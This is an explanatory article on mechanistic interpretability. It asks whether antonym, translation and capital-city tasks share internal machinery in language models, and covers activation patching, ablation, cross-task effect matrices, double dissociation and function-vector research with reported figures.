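# Do antonyms, translation and capital cities share machinery inside language models? How cross-task effects are measured and what they show

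## What it means for two tasks to share machinery

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the process, it learns many small skills that nobody programmed in, such as giving the opposite of a word, translating a word, or naming a country's capital. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have asked whether such skills use the same internal parts or different ones. The answer matters in practice because editing one skill is likely to disturb another that shares its parts.

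The skills in question are relational tasks: each maps an input word to an output word by one fixed relation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, assembled more than 40 simple tasks, most of them of this kind. Three of them serve as running examples:

- antonym: hot → cold
- English to French: hot → chaud
- country to capital: France → Paris

The antonym and translation tasks can take the same input word, so only the relation determines which answer is correct. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such tasks as a concept plus a relation, in which "China" and "capital city" give "Beijing". Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, got every answer right on the paper's three sets of tasks (country facts, word translation and changes to verbs).

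A model could get a perfect score on all three tasks in very different ways. It might have one general mechanism that takes the relation as an input, much as a single lookup routine can search any table. It might have separate parts for antonyms, French and capitals, with no overlap. Or it might have a mix of shared and separate parts, which seems most likely before any experiment, since the model must read a word at the start and produce one at the end in all three tasks.

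A model may use more than one mechanism even for a single task. In a two-step task such as giving the Spanish for the opposite of "hot", a model could pass through "cold" or go straight to "frío". *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found both patterns. On some inputs the intermediate word appeared inside the model, while on others the model seemed to go straight to the answer. Interventions on the intermediate step had clearly different effects in the two cases.

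### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it:

residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

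An attention head copies information from other token positions into the current one. The feed-forward layer processes one position at a time, and its individual units are called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model used in much of this research, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, count 835,584 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, so there is plenty of room for different tasks to use separate machinery.

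Researchers usually show the model which task to do by giving examples. A prompt might list "hot → cold" and "tall → short", then end with "early →", which the model continues with "late". In this process, called in-context learning, the model infers the task from the prompt and its weights stay the same. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, a 2021 model, on queries it had answered correctly after ten examples. Given only the input word, it got just 5.5% right, averaged over six tasks. Information about the relation therefore has to travel from the examples to the final position, where the model produces the answer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions.

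A useful comparison prompt keeps the examples but shuffles the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "short". This preserves the vocabulary and layout but removes the relation between each word and its answer. Any difference in the model's activations between the original prompt and the shuffled one is a candidate for how the model represents the task.

### Correlational and causal evidence

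Two tasks may produce similar vectors in a model's residual stream, or the lists of their most active neurons may overlap. These similarities are correlational evidence of shared machinery, because the researcher only observes the model as it runs. To get causal evidence, the researcher has to insert, swap or remove something during the run and check whether the output changes. Brain research makes the same distinction. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes how investigators typically first find brain activity that varies with a behaviour, then interfere with the region to see whether the behaviour suffers.

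*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) shows that a readout can suggest a shared mechanism even when interventions find little or no effect. The paper studies a direction in the activations (the internal values) of the open model Qwen2.5-7B that tracks whether the prompt or the model's memory has authority over the answer. A direction found on facts about states also distinguished these two cases on facts about countries, with a score between 0.995 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet importing it into the country task had an effect of 0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the reverse transfer had an effect of −0.008. These interventions changed one layer at a time, so changing several at once might have had a larger effect.

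Overlap in components has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that two relations could share many neurons even when switching off either relation's neurons did little damage to the other.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. This definition is strict, and few real experiments give such an all-or-nothing result. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) has more workable criteria. It treats a set of internal features as sufficient if activating them improves performance, necessary if suppressing them degrades it, and specific if matched random features do not have the same effect. Most disputes in this area are about which of these three an experiment has shown.

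### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces one internal value with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one feed-forward layer with the saved value.
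3. See how far the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other layers.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so the patch cannot locate whatever handles English or places in general. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would trace the relation instead of the landmark. The equivalent for antonyms and translation is to keep the query "hot" and change the examples before it from antonyms to French translations.

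The result of patching also depends on its direction. Patching from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from the corrupted prompt into the working one tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. For example, if a later component needs signals from both head X and head Y, restoring X alone does not repair the task, but corrupting X alone breaks it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring X repairs the task, and corrupting X does no harm because Y still works.

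Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on a corrupted input. Zero is the simplest choice, but Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that it can lie outside the range of values the rest of the model normally receives, and that performance may fall for that reason alone.

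Mean ablation also has a drawback, because it can miss part of a head's effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant part, which is its average over some reference data, and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation leaves the constant part in place. This can matter a great deal for relational tasks. A head that marks the current task as "antonym" may write nearly the same vector on every antonym prompt, so replacing its output with an average over antonym prompts would leave the mark almost unchanged. Sometimes the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads most important for a set of school maths problems cut performance on those problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

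A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because other components can compensate for the one removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are normally idle on a task and take over when another head fails. The compensation is usually partial. In one experiment they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the component still had a visible effect, though a much smaller one.

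### The cross-task effect matrix

To compare tasks, a researcher finds the components that task A uses, intervenes on them, and tests the model on task B. Doing this for every ordered pair fills a cross-task effect matrix, a table whose cell (A, B) gives the change in performance on B after intervening on what A uses. A common measure for the cells is the relative accuracy drop:

drop(A, B) = (original accuracy on B − accuracy on B after the intervention) / original accuracy on B

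A value of 0 means the intervention did not change performance on task B, and 1 means the model lost all ability to do it. A negative value means the intervention improved performance. Liu and colleagues use the same formula but put the tested relation first in their indices, so readers need to swap the rows and columns of their table to match the order used here.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model scores 80% on antonyms, 50% on translation and 90% on capitals. Removing the components for antonyms brings antonym accuracy down to 16%, and (80 − 16) / 80 = 0.80. Translation slips from 50% to 48%, a drop of 0.04. Capitals stay at 90%. Those three results make up the top row of a matrix for a model with separate machinery:

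| Invented: separate | Test: antonym | Test: translation | Test: capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove antonym's parts | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Remove translation's parts | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Remove capital's parts | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With shared machinery the damage spreads across the whole table:

| Invented: shared | Test: antonym | Test: translation | Test: capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove antonym's parts | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
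| Remove translation's parts | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Remove capital's parts | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

And in a one-way effect, removing the parts for antonyms hurts translation (from 50% to 20%, a drop of 0.60), while removing the parts for translation barely touches antonyms:

| Invented: one-way | Test: antonym | Test: translation | Test: capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove antonym's parts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
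| Remove translation's parts | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Remove capital's parts | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

A measure of overlap could not produce this last table, because the number of neurons two tasks have in common is the same whichever task comes first. Removing one task's components and testing the other can give a different result from doing the reverse. Han and colleagues tested 46 tasks, which gave them 46 × 45 = 2,070 ordered pairs. They left out the diagonal, where a task is tested with its own components removed, because damage there is expected and would not have helped them compare tasks within and across broad domains. The diagonal is still useful for judging whether tasks are separate. If removing the supposed antonym components does not hurt antonyms, zeros in the rest of that row are not evidence that the other tasks use different components.

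Any such table can mislead in two other ways. Dividing by the original accuracy inflates changes on tasks the model was already bad at. A fall from 10% to 5% counts as 0.50, while a fall from 90% to 85% counts as 0.06. The shared pattern also appears if the intervention has simply broken the model's ability to produce text. The usual check is to remove the same number of components at random. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing five random heads lowered accuracy on the maths problems by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large, while removing the five chosen heads lowered it by 40.6%. The chosen components could still serve text generation in general, so it helps to test an unrelated task as well.

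### Double dissociation

The separate pattern has long been known in the study of brain injury. A patient who loses one ability and keeps another shows a dissociation, but the lost ability may have been the harder one. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, which *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes in detail. It requires two patients with damage in different places, one impaired on task II but not task I and the other the reverse, because difficulty alone can't easily explain both results.

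The classic pair of cases comes from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in a row. This one-way pattern fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which everything entering long-term memory passed through short-term memory first. A later patient, KF, showed that this order was wrong. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Tim Shallice, later one of the psychologists who studied KF, at first called the case "theoretically impossible".

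Shallice also showed that the test can fail if it compares each patient's scores across tasks. In an invented example, mild damage to a single system leaves one patient with 95% on task I and 70% on task II, and severe damage to the same system leaves another with 10% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, but the mildly injured one is better at both than the other patient, so one system with two degrees of damage explains both sets of scores. The sound comparison is between patients on the same task. In a cross-task effect matrix, this means comparing effects within each column. Removing antonym's parts should harm antonyms more than removing translation's parts does, and the reverse should hold for translation.

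Even a proper crossover does not prove that there are separate modules. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single small network to form English past tenses, both regular and exceptional. Intact, it got all of them right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on exceptions. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60% of cases during training, it scored 38% and 97%, which gave a textbook double dissociation within one network. Both impairments acted during learning, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to ablating a trained model.

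A closer match is David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), in which the network was damaged after training. Damaging one set of connections mainly hurt abstract words and damaging another mainly hurt concrete ones, although the network used both sets for both kinds of word. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett add that some apparent dissociations in a single-mechanism network are just the tails of a bell curve, so a researcher who tries enough lesions will find a few by chance. Davies sensibly argues that a double dissociation can make one explanation more likely than another without proving it.

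The test is cleaner in language models than in patients. A researcher can choose exactly what to remove, put it back, and make both lesions in the same model. Neuropsychologists comparing two patients must assume that their brains were organised the same way before the injury. The model also does no relearning between lesion and test, though backup heads can still compensate for what was removed.

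In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) came close to a double dissociation in Llama 2. They identified heads that copy whole word meanings and other heads that copy one token at a time, then replaced each group's outputs with averages over random documents. Without the meaning-copying heads, the model became less accurate at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text verbatim. Without the token-copying heads, it could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still do the meaning-based tasks. It could copy ordinary English words with either group removed, since either route is enough. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and one of the four models tested, Pythia, gave less clear results without the token-copying heads.

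Performance on translation and antonyms fell together in that experiment, which suggests but does not show that the two relations share a mechanism. The heads in question carry the meaning of the input word, which any task about meaning needs. The model could still have separate machinery for "opposite of" and "French for" at a later stage.

### What an arrow between two tasks means

Results like these can be drawn as a map with arrows between tasks. An arrow from A to B stands for one cell of the matrix and means that intervening on what A uses changes performance on B. It does not show that the model performs A and then B. Liu and colleagues found that switching off neurons for the relation between athletes and their sport damaged answers about the position an athlete plays, with no comparable effect in the other direction. They suggest that the model probably has to identify the sport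 before it can infer the position. That is a reasonable guess, but they switched the neurons off for the whole run, so this doesn't show which came first. The result would also look the same if questions about positions were simply easier to disrupt.

The choice of cut-off can also produce an arrow. Suppose antonyms and translation both depend on the same head, which ranks third in importance for antonyms and twelfth for translation, and a researcher removes the top ten heads for each task in turn. Removing the top ten for antonyms hurts both tasks because it removes the shared head, while removing the top ten for translation leaves that head in place. The map then shows an arrow from antonyms to translation, although both tasks use the head and neither comes before the other.

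Researchers need a different experiment to find the order of the steps. Path patching, a refinement that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, lets a change in one component reach only a single later component, so researchers can check whether one step's output feeds the next.

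## The same attention heads carry different tasks

When a model infers a relation such as "antonym" or "capital" from the examples in its prompt, it must represent that relation internally by the time it answers. Todd and colleagues tried to extract this representation and move it into another prompt. In a crude first test, they ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the final position after layer 12. They then added this average at the same layer while the model processed a new word with no examples, and GPT-J gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The residual stream at that point therefore contains usable information about the relation, mixed with other information. Their full method traces the information about the relation to a small number of attention heads.

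### How to extract a function vector

The researchers first run the model on correct prompts for one task t, each with ten examples and a new query word. For every attention head h, they average the head's output a at the final position over n such prompts (100 in the paper):

ā(h, t) = [a(h, p₁) + a(h, p₂) + … + a(h, pₙ)] / n

The query word differs from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes most of what is specific to "hot" or "tall" and keeps what the prompts share.

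Next they take a prompt p* for the same task with its answers shuffled. They replace the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts and see how much the probability of the correct answer y rises. This is the head's indirect effect:

effect(h, p*) = P(y | p*, with head h set to ā(h, t)) − P(y | p*)

If "cold" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.14 once the head is patched, the effect is 0.04. Averaging over 25 shuffled prompts for each task, and then over all tasks, gives the average indirect effect, or AIE:

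AIE(h) = average over tasks of [average over shuffled prompts of effect(h, p*)]

Finally, they keep the heads with the highest AIE, a set called A, and add up the average outputs of those heads on one task:

v(t) = sum of ā(h, t) over all heads h in A

The result, v(t), is the function vector for task t. The researchers add it to the residual stream at the final position of a new prompt, usually about a third of the way through the model's layers.

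The set A contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. No single head has a large effect; the highest AIE in GPT-J is about 0.053. The chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and take their information mainly from the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "short".

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced a similar method on the same day, as Todd and colleagues note on their project page. Hendel and colleagues took the whole residual stream at the final position of a middle layer as their vector, using a dummy query so that it would not depend on the real one. They then overwrote the same position with this vector in a run that had only the new query. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in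 the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, the figure was 10–20%.

A task vector of this kind combines the output of every earlier component, so it cannot show which heads matter. But Hendel and colleagues also tested vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, which the model did correctly 96% of the time. When the researchers kept those examples and inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the inserted task with 77% and 78% accuracy. Three pairs are a small sample, but in all of them the vector mostly overrode the examples.

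### What the vectors do

Function vectors work well for such a simple intervention. When Todd and colleagues added the vector to prompts without examples, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Both models could already answer these queries when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can elicit. When the prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, adding the vector raised accuracy to 90.8% in GPT-J and 96.5% in Llama 2 70B.

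The average hides large differences between the tasks. The researchers also decoded each vector, which means treating it as if it were the model's final internal state and listing the words it makes most likely. They then built a new vector that decoded to the same top 100 words and tested whether it worked as well. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Task | Accuracy with the function vector | Accuracy with a vector rebuilt from the top 100 words | Top decoded words |
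|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | stray symbols and fragments such as "masc" and "embr" |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |

When decoded into words, the capital vector looks like a list of possible answers, and a vector rebuilt from those words reproduces much of its effect. The antonym vector decodes to words about opposition, and the French translation vector decodes to nothing readable. Rebuilding these two from their top words reproduces almost none of their effect, so they must hold information that this decoding misses.

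Even the capital vector does more than raise the probability of every capital. After the query "South Africa", it raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, compared with 1.3 for "London". The vector is the same for every country, so later parts of the model must combine it with the query. This is presumably why adding a function vector in the last third of the network has almost no effect, since too few layers remain to act on it. The antonym vector also can't just be a fixed offset between words, because no single offset could turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" back into "hot".

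A function vector is therefore closer to an instruction than to an answer. It specifies the task, and other components carry it out. Even if the same heads specify the task for both antonyms and capitals, different components may find the answers.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the basic effect in newer models. It tested task vectors on 14 simple tasks in the Gemma 3 models, and the vectors worked on 12. On the other two, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with 32 examples. These two tasks were also hard to transfer in the Qwen3 models.

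Li and colleagues also checked where in the prompt a usable vector forms. A simple classifier could identify the task from activations at many token positions, but vectors from most of those positions did not make the model do the task. The ones that did came mainly from the colon just before an answer. A researcher who relied on the classifier would have concluded that the task representation was active throughout the prompt. For longer tasks that required the model to keep track of a state or chain several steps, the information was more spread out, so results from one-word relations may not extend to them.

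### Shared carrier, separate content

These results suggest that the same attention heads carry task information for antonyms, French translation and capital cities, but that the information they carry differs from task to task.

On this reading, whether a model looks modular would depend on the intervention. Removing the shared heads should damage every task, as in the shared matrix in the previous section. Swapping one task's vector for another's should change which task the model does without harming its ability to do either. Both results would be correct, because the tasks share heads but have separate vectors.

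The first half of this reading is weaker than it looks, because the method itself partly produces the common set of heads. Todd and colleagues rank heads by their effect averaged over 18 tasks in GPT-J, then use the same top ten for every task. Suppose that head X raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.20 on antonyms and does nothing elsewhere, while head Y raises it by 0.02 on all 18 tasks. X gets an AIE of 0.20 / 18 = 0.011 and Y gets 0.02, so Y ranks higher, although X matters ten times as much for antonyms. Because the method uses one list of heads for all tasks, it could not have shown that antonyms and capitals use different heads, even if they did.

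Function vectors built from one common list of ten heads, chosen by averaging over 18 tasks, reached 46.1% on 34 additional tasks in GPT-J. If every task relied on its own heads, the list would contain few that mattered for any given task, and most of the vectors would do little. Some of the additional tasks involve finding an item in the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list of animals. Todd and colleagues had ranked the heads using only tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, so the list also worked on a kind of task that was not used to choose it.

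Other results suggest that tasks share a core set of heads and that some tasks use additional ones. For most tasks, accuracy levelled off at about ten heads, but for some it kept rising as the researchers added more. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on finding synonyms, naming an athlete's sport, judging sentiment or making a first letter lowercase. These tasks may depend on heads outside the shared set, though inserting a vector could fail for other reasons.

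Todd and colleagues also map the indirect effects separately for each task. They describe the most important heads as "fairly consistent across tasks", and a visual comparison of the maps supports this. They don't give a number for the overlap between each pair of tasks, which would be needed to compare antonyms with capitals.

### Choosing the heads on other tasks

One way to answer the objection is to choose heads using some tasks and test their removal on others. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) does this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test their removal. Removing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy on the test tasks much more than removing the same number of random heads.

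Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Many researchers had regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Among the top 2% of heads by each measure, the two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did when heads were removed at random. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

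This is good evidence that a common set of heads is needed across tasks, whereas Todd and colleagues had shown only sufficiency. It only partly answers the objection, because the 26 scoring tasks still contribute to a single average. Yin and Steinhardt also split most of the tasks at random, so similar tasks, such as translation into French and into German, could end up on opposite sides of the split, and four of the test tasks were variations on existing ones. The main result is also an average over the test tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether antonyms need these heads more than capitals do.

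A stricter test is to select the heads for each task separately and then compare the lists. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, did this for two families of number rules in three small Pythia models. Each prompt shows four pairs of digits labelled A or B, and the model must label a fifth pair. A rule in the first family might be that the digits add up to more than 7, and a rule in the second that their sum is divisible by 3. In Pythia-410M, the first family's list had 14 heads and the second's had 11, with 8 heads on both. Two random lists of those lengths, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share fewer than one head on average. In Pythia-1B, the lists had 13 and 14 heads and shared 10.

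These overlaps are large, and they don't result from averaging over tasks. But the two families also use the same layout and answer letters, which could account for much of the overlap. The models also did poorly on the tasks, scoring only 55–61% on a two-way choice.

The heads on Wang's lists are either writers, which push the model towards the correct answer, or cancellers, which push it away. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In Pythia-410M, on the first family, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29, and removing both groups barely changed them. A zero in a cross-task effect matrix could therefore be the sum of two large, opposite effects.

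Wang then tested Pythia-410M's two groups of heads on antonyms and capitals. Removing the writers found on either rule family made the correct antonym and the correct capital less likely, so heads chosen on number rules support both word relations. The cancellers were less consistent. Removing them made the correct capital slightly more likely, as it had on the number rules. But removing the cancellers from the first family lowered the correct antonym's score by 1.56, so these heads support the right answer on antonyms even though they work against it on number rules. If the other scores stay the same, that drop cuts the correct antonym's odds against any other word to about a fifth.

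A head can therefore have opposite effects on two tasks. Neither a list of shared heads nor a ranking by the size of each head's effect, ignoring its sign, shows this. Todd and colleagues build function vectors only from heads with large positive effects. Wang chose heads by a different procedure, so the cancellers may not be among the heads that make up a function vector.

Other studies also find that different selection procedures identify different heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two rankings in Gemma 2 2B. The heads ranked highest by indirect effect are in layers 12 to 15, while those ranked highest by the task-related part of their average output are in layers 6 to 9. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another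 group of heads that produce representations of the task, and found that it had little overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found almost no overlap between the heads with the largest indirect effects and those whose outputs stay most similar when the prompt's format changes.

Two procedures for finding heads sometimes converge. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for heads that predict the next symbol in an abstract pattern, whatever the actual words are, and found that their outputs behave much like function vectors. Still, it is safer to say that many simple tasks depend on an overlapping group of heads in the early and middle layers than to say that they share a single fixed set of function-vector heads, because the exact membership depends on how researchers look for it.

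### How the examples add up

If the heads are shared, they should do something similar on every task. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a separate team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the heads build a function vector from the examples in a single prompt. They located the heads separately for each model and task, so their method did not require the same heads for every task.

They first blocked attention so that the final position could receive information from only one example and the query. This gave a small function vector for each example. They then tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum:

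v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector from example i alone, and the weights are the same for a whole batch of prompts. The mean cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the real vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Inserting the rebuilt vector into prompts without examples recovered most of the real vector's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had already proposed that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples.

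The weights depend partly on how informative an example is. In ordinary prompts, such as those for country to capital, later examples got more attention. When Wang and colleagues mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones that fitted two tasks, such as "change a letter" and "copy the word", the heads gave more attention to the clear ones. To find the cause, the researchers gave the ambiguous examples the clear examples' keys, which are the internal vectors that determine how much attention an example receives. This removed the preference.

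The preference grew stronger when information could pass between the examples in the lower layers, as it does in the normal model. The model appears to use information from the other examples to identify which examples settle the question, and the function-vector heads then weight those more heavily.

The same procedure of collecting, weighting and adding worked across the tasks in the study. That fits the idea of a shared carrier, since nothing in the procedure is specific to antonyms or capitals and the content comes from the examples. But the procedure could also work if two tasks used separate groups of heads.

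### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors for different tasks live in the same space, a researcher can try arithmetic on them. Todd and colleagues gave models a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and defined four tasks on it. First-Copy returns "Italy", Last-Copy returns "France", First-Capital returns "Rome" and Last-Capital returns "Paris". They then built a vector for Last-Capital out of the other three:

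v(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy)

This arithmetic is exact if each vector is the sum of one part for choosing a word and one part for transforming it. The right-hand side is then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy). The "first" and "copy" parts cancel, which leaves last + capital. If the two parts interact, so that the "capital" part is different when the model takes the last word instead of the first, the two sides are no longer equal and the sum should work less well.

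The next table compares using the composed vector with using a vector extracted directly from Last-Capital prompts and with giving the model ten examples in the prompt. It also gives the same comparison for antonyms and French. Unlike the accuracies above, these figures include queries that the model gets wrong even with examples.

| Task | Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
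|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Capital | GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Last-Capital | Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Last-Antonym | GPT-J | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Last-Antonym | Llama 2 70B | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Last-English-French | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Last-English-French | Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector scores 0.60 on capitals, nearly twice the score with ten examples and four times that of the vector extracted from the capitals task itself. It fails on antonyms and French translation, scoring 0.07 and 0.06.

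The GPT-J results are weak evidence that the model handles choosing and transforming as separate steps for capitals but not for the other two relations. The vector extracted directly from Last-Antonym prompts scores only 0.02, and if one vector can't trigger the task at all, the failure of a composed vector doesn't show whether the steps are separable. French is a better candidate for a real failure of composition, since the composed vector scores 0.06 and the extracted one 0.16, but both are weak.

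In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector did at least as well as the extracted one on all eight tasks that Todd and colleagues tried. Last-Antonym, which failed in GPT-J, rose to 0.47, so that failure was not inherent to antonyms. The composed French vector scored only 0.17, but the extracted one scored 0.13, so the low score reflects the general weakness of function vectors for translation. Composition worked less consistently in Llama 2 13B, where the composed vector for Last-Capital scored 0.37 and the extracted one 0.73.

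Todd and colleagues suggest that models may use complementary mechanisms to choose a word from the context and to transform it. The 70B results fit this well. They also suggest that antonyms and capitals could share the step that finds the input word but use different steps to transform it, which a simple comparison of the two tasks would miss. However, the last country in the list is also the closest to the position where the model answers, so the model may choose it by default. Inserting the plain country-to-capital vector after the same lists would test this by showing how much the "last" part of the composed vector contributes.

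### Fine-tuned vectors and human judgments

A function vector extracted from attention heads is not the best vector for its task. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, took the original vectors as a starting point and improved them by training. They kept all of the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the numbers in the vector, to make the correct answers to a small set of word pairs more likely. For some relations they used as few as ten pairs. The training objective also includes a penalty on the length of the vector:

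loss = prediction error on the word pairs + λ × length of the vector

Accuracy without examples, averaged over simple relations such as antonym, French and capital, rose sharply:

| Model | No vector | Original vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.4% | 16.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-J | 5.1% | 54.1% | 87.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.3% | 68.5% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8% | 65.9% | 90.0% |

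With a fine-tuned vector at layer 12, the three larger models get 87–90% of the answers right, and GPT-2 Medium gets 62%. The original vectors fell short largely because of how researchers had built them. Low scores for particular relations, including the composition failures above, may also reflect how the vectors were built. But a fine-tuned vector is no longer a sum of head outputs, so its success shows what the later layers can respond to and adds no evidence about which heads carry the task.

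Kang and colleagues next asked whether the vectors of known relations could be combined to express a new one. They assembled 118 relations and tested the models on analogies such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?". They inserted each of the 118 vectors in turn after "blindness" and measured how likely "sight" became. Relations that made it more likely got a higher weight, and another set of trained numbers then adjusted the weights. They added the weighted vectors together to form the composite function vector, which they inserted after "poverty".

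An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five. On 40 analogies between distant subjects, the composite vector raised accuracy from 42.5% to 61.0% in GPT-J and from 57.5% to 74.0% in Llama 3.1. Most of that improvement remained without the trained adjustment, with accuracy at 56.5% in GPT-J and 72.0% in Llama 3.1. On 374 problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 49.1% in GPT-J and from 52.7% to 58.8% in Llama 3.1. The vector made little difference on easy analogies between closely related subjects, where accuracy in Llama 3.1 fell from 87.5% to 85.0%.

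Function vectors for different relations therefore share some content. If each relation had its own arbitrary code, mixing the codes of familiar relations would be unlikely to help with an unfamiliar one. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the results varied a good deal between training runs and there were only 40 distant analogies, so each problem counts for 2.5 percentage points.

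The same team compared the models with people. In two earlier experiments, human participants had judged how similar the relations in different word pairs were. They saw "black and white" as closer to "happy and sad" than to "happy and joyful", for example. Kang and colleagues inserted function vectors while the models processed the same word pairs, then correlated the similarities between the resulting activations with the human judgments:

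| Model | Experiment | No vector | Original vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1 | 0.574 | 0.778 | 0.807 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2 | 0.584 | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| GPT-J | 1 | 0.423 | 0.779 | 0.788 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 0.611 | 0.668 | 0.831 |
| Llama 2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 0.730 | 0.658 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1 | 0.670 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.749 |

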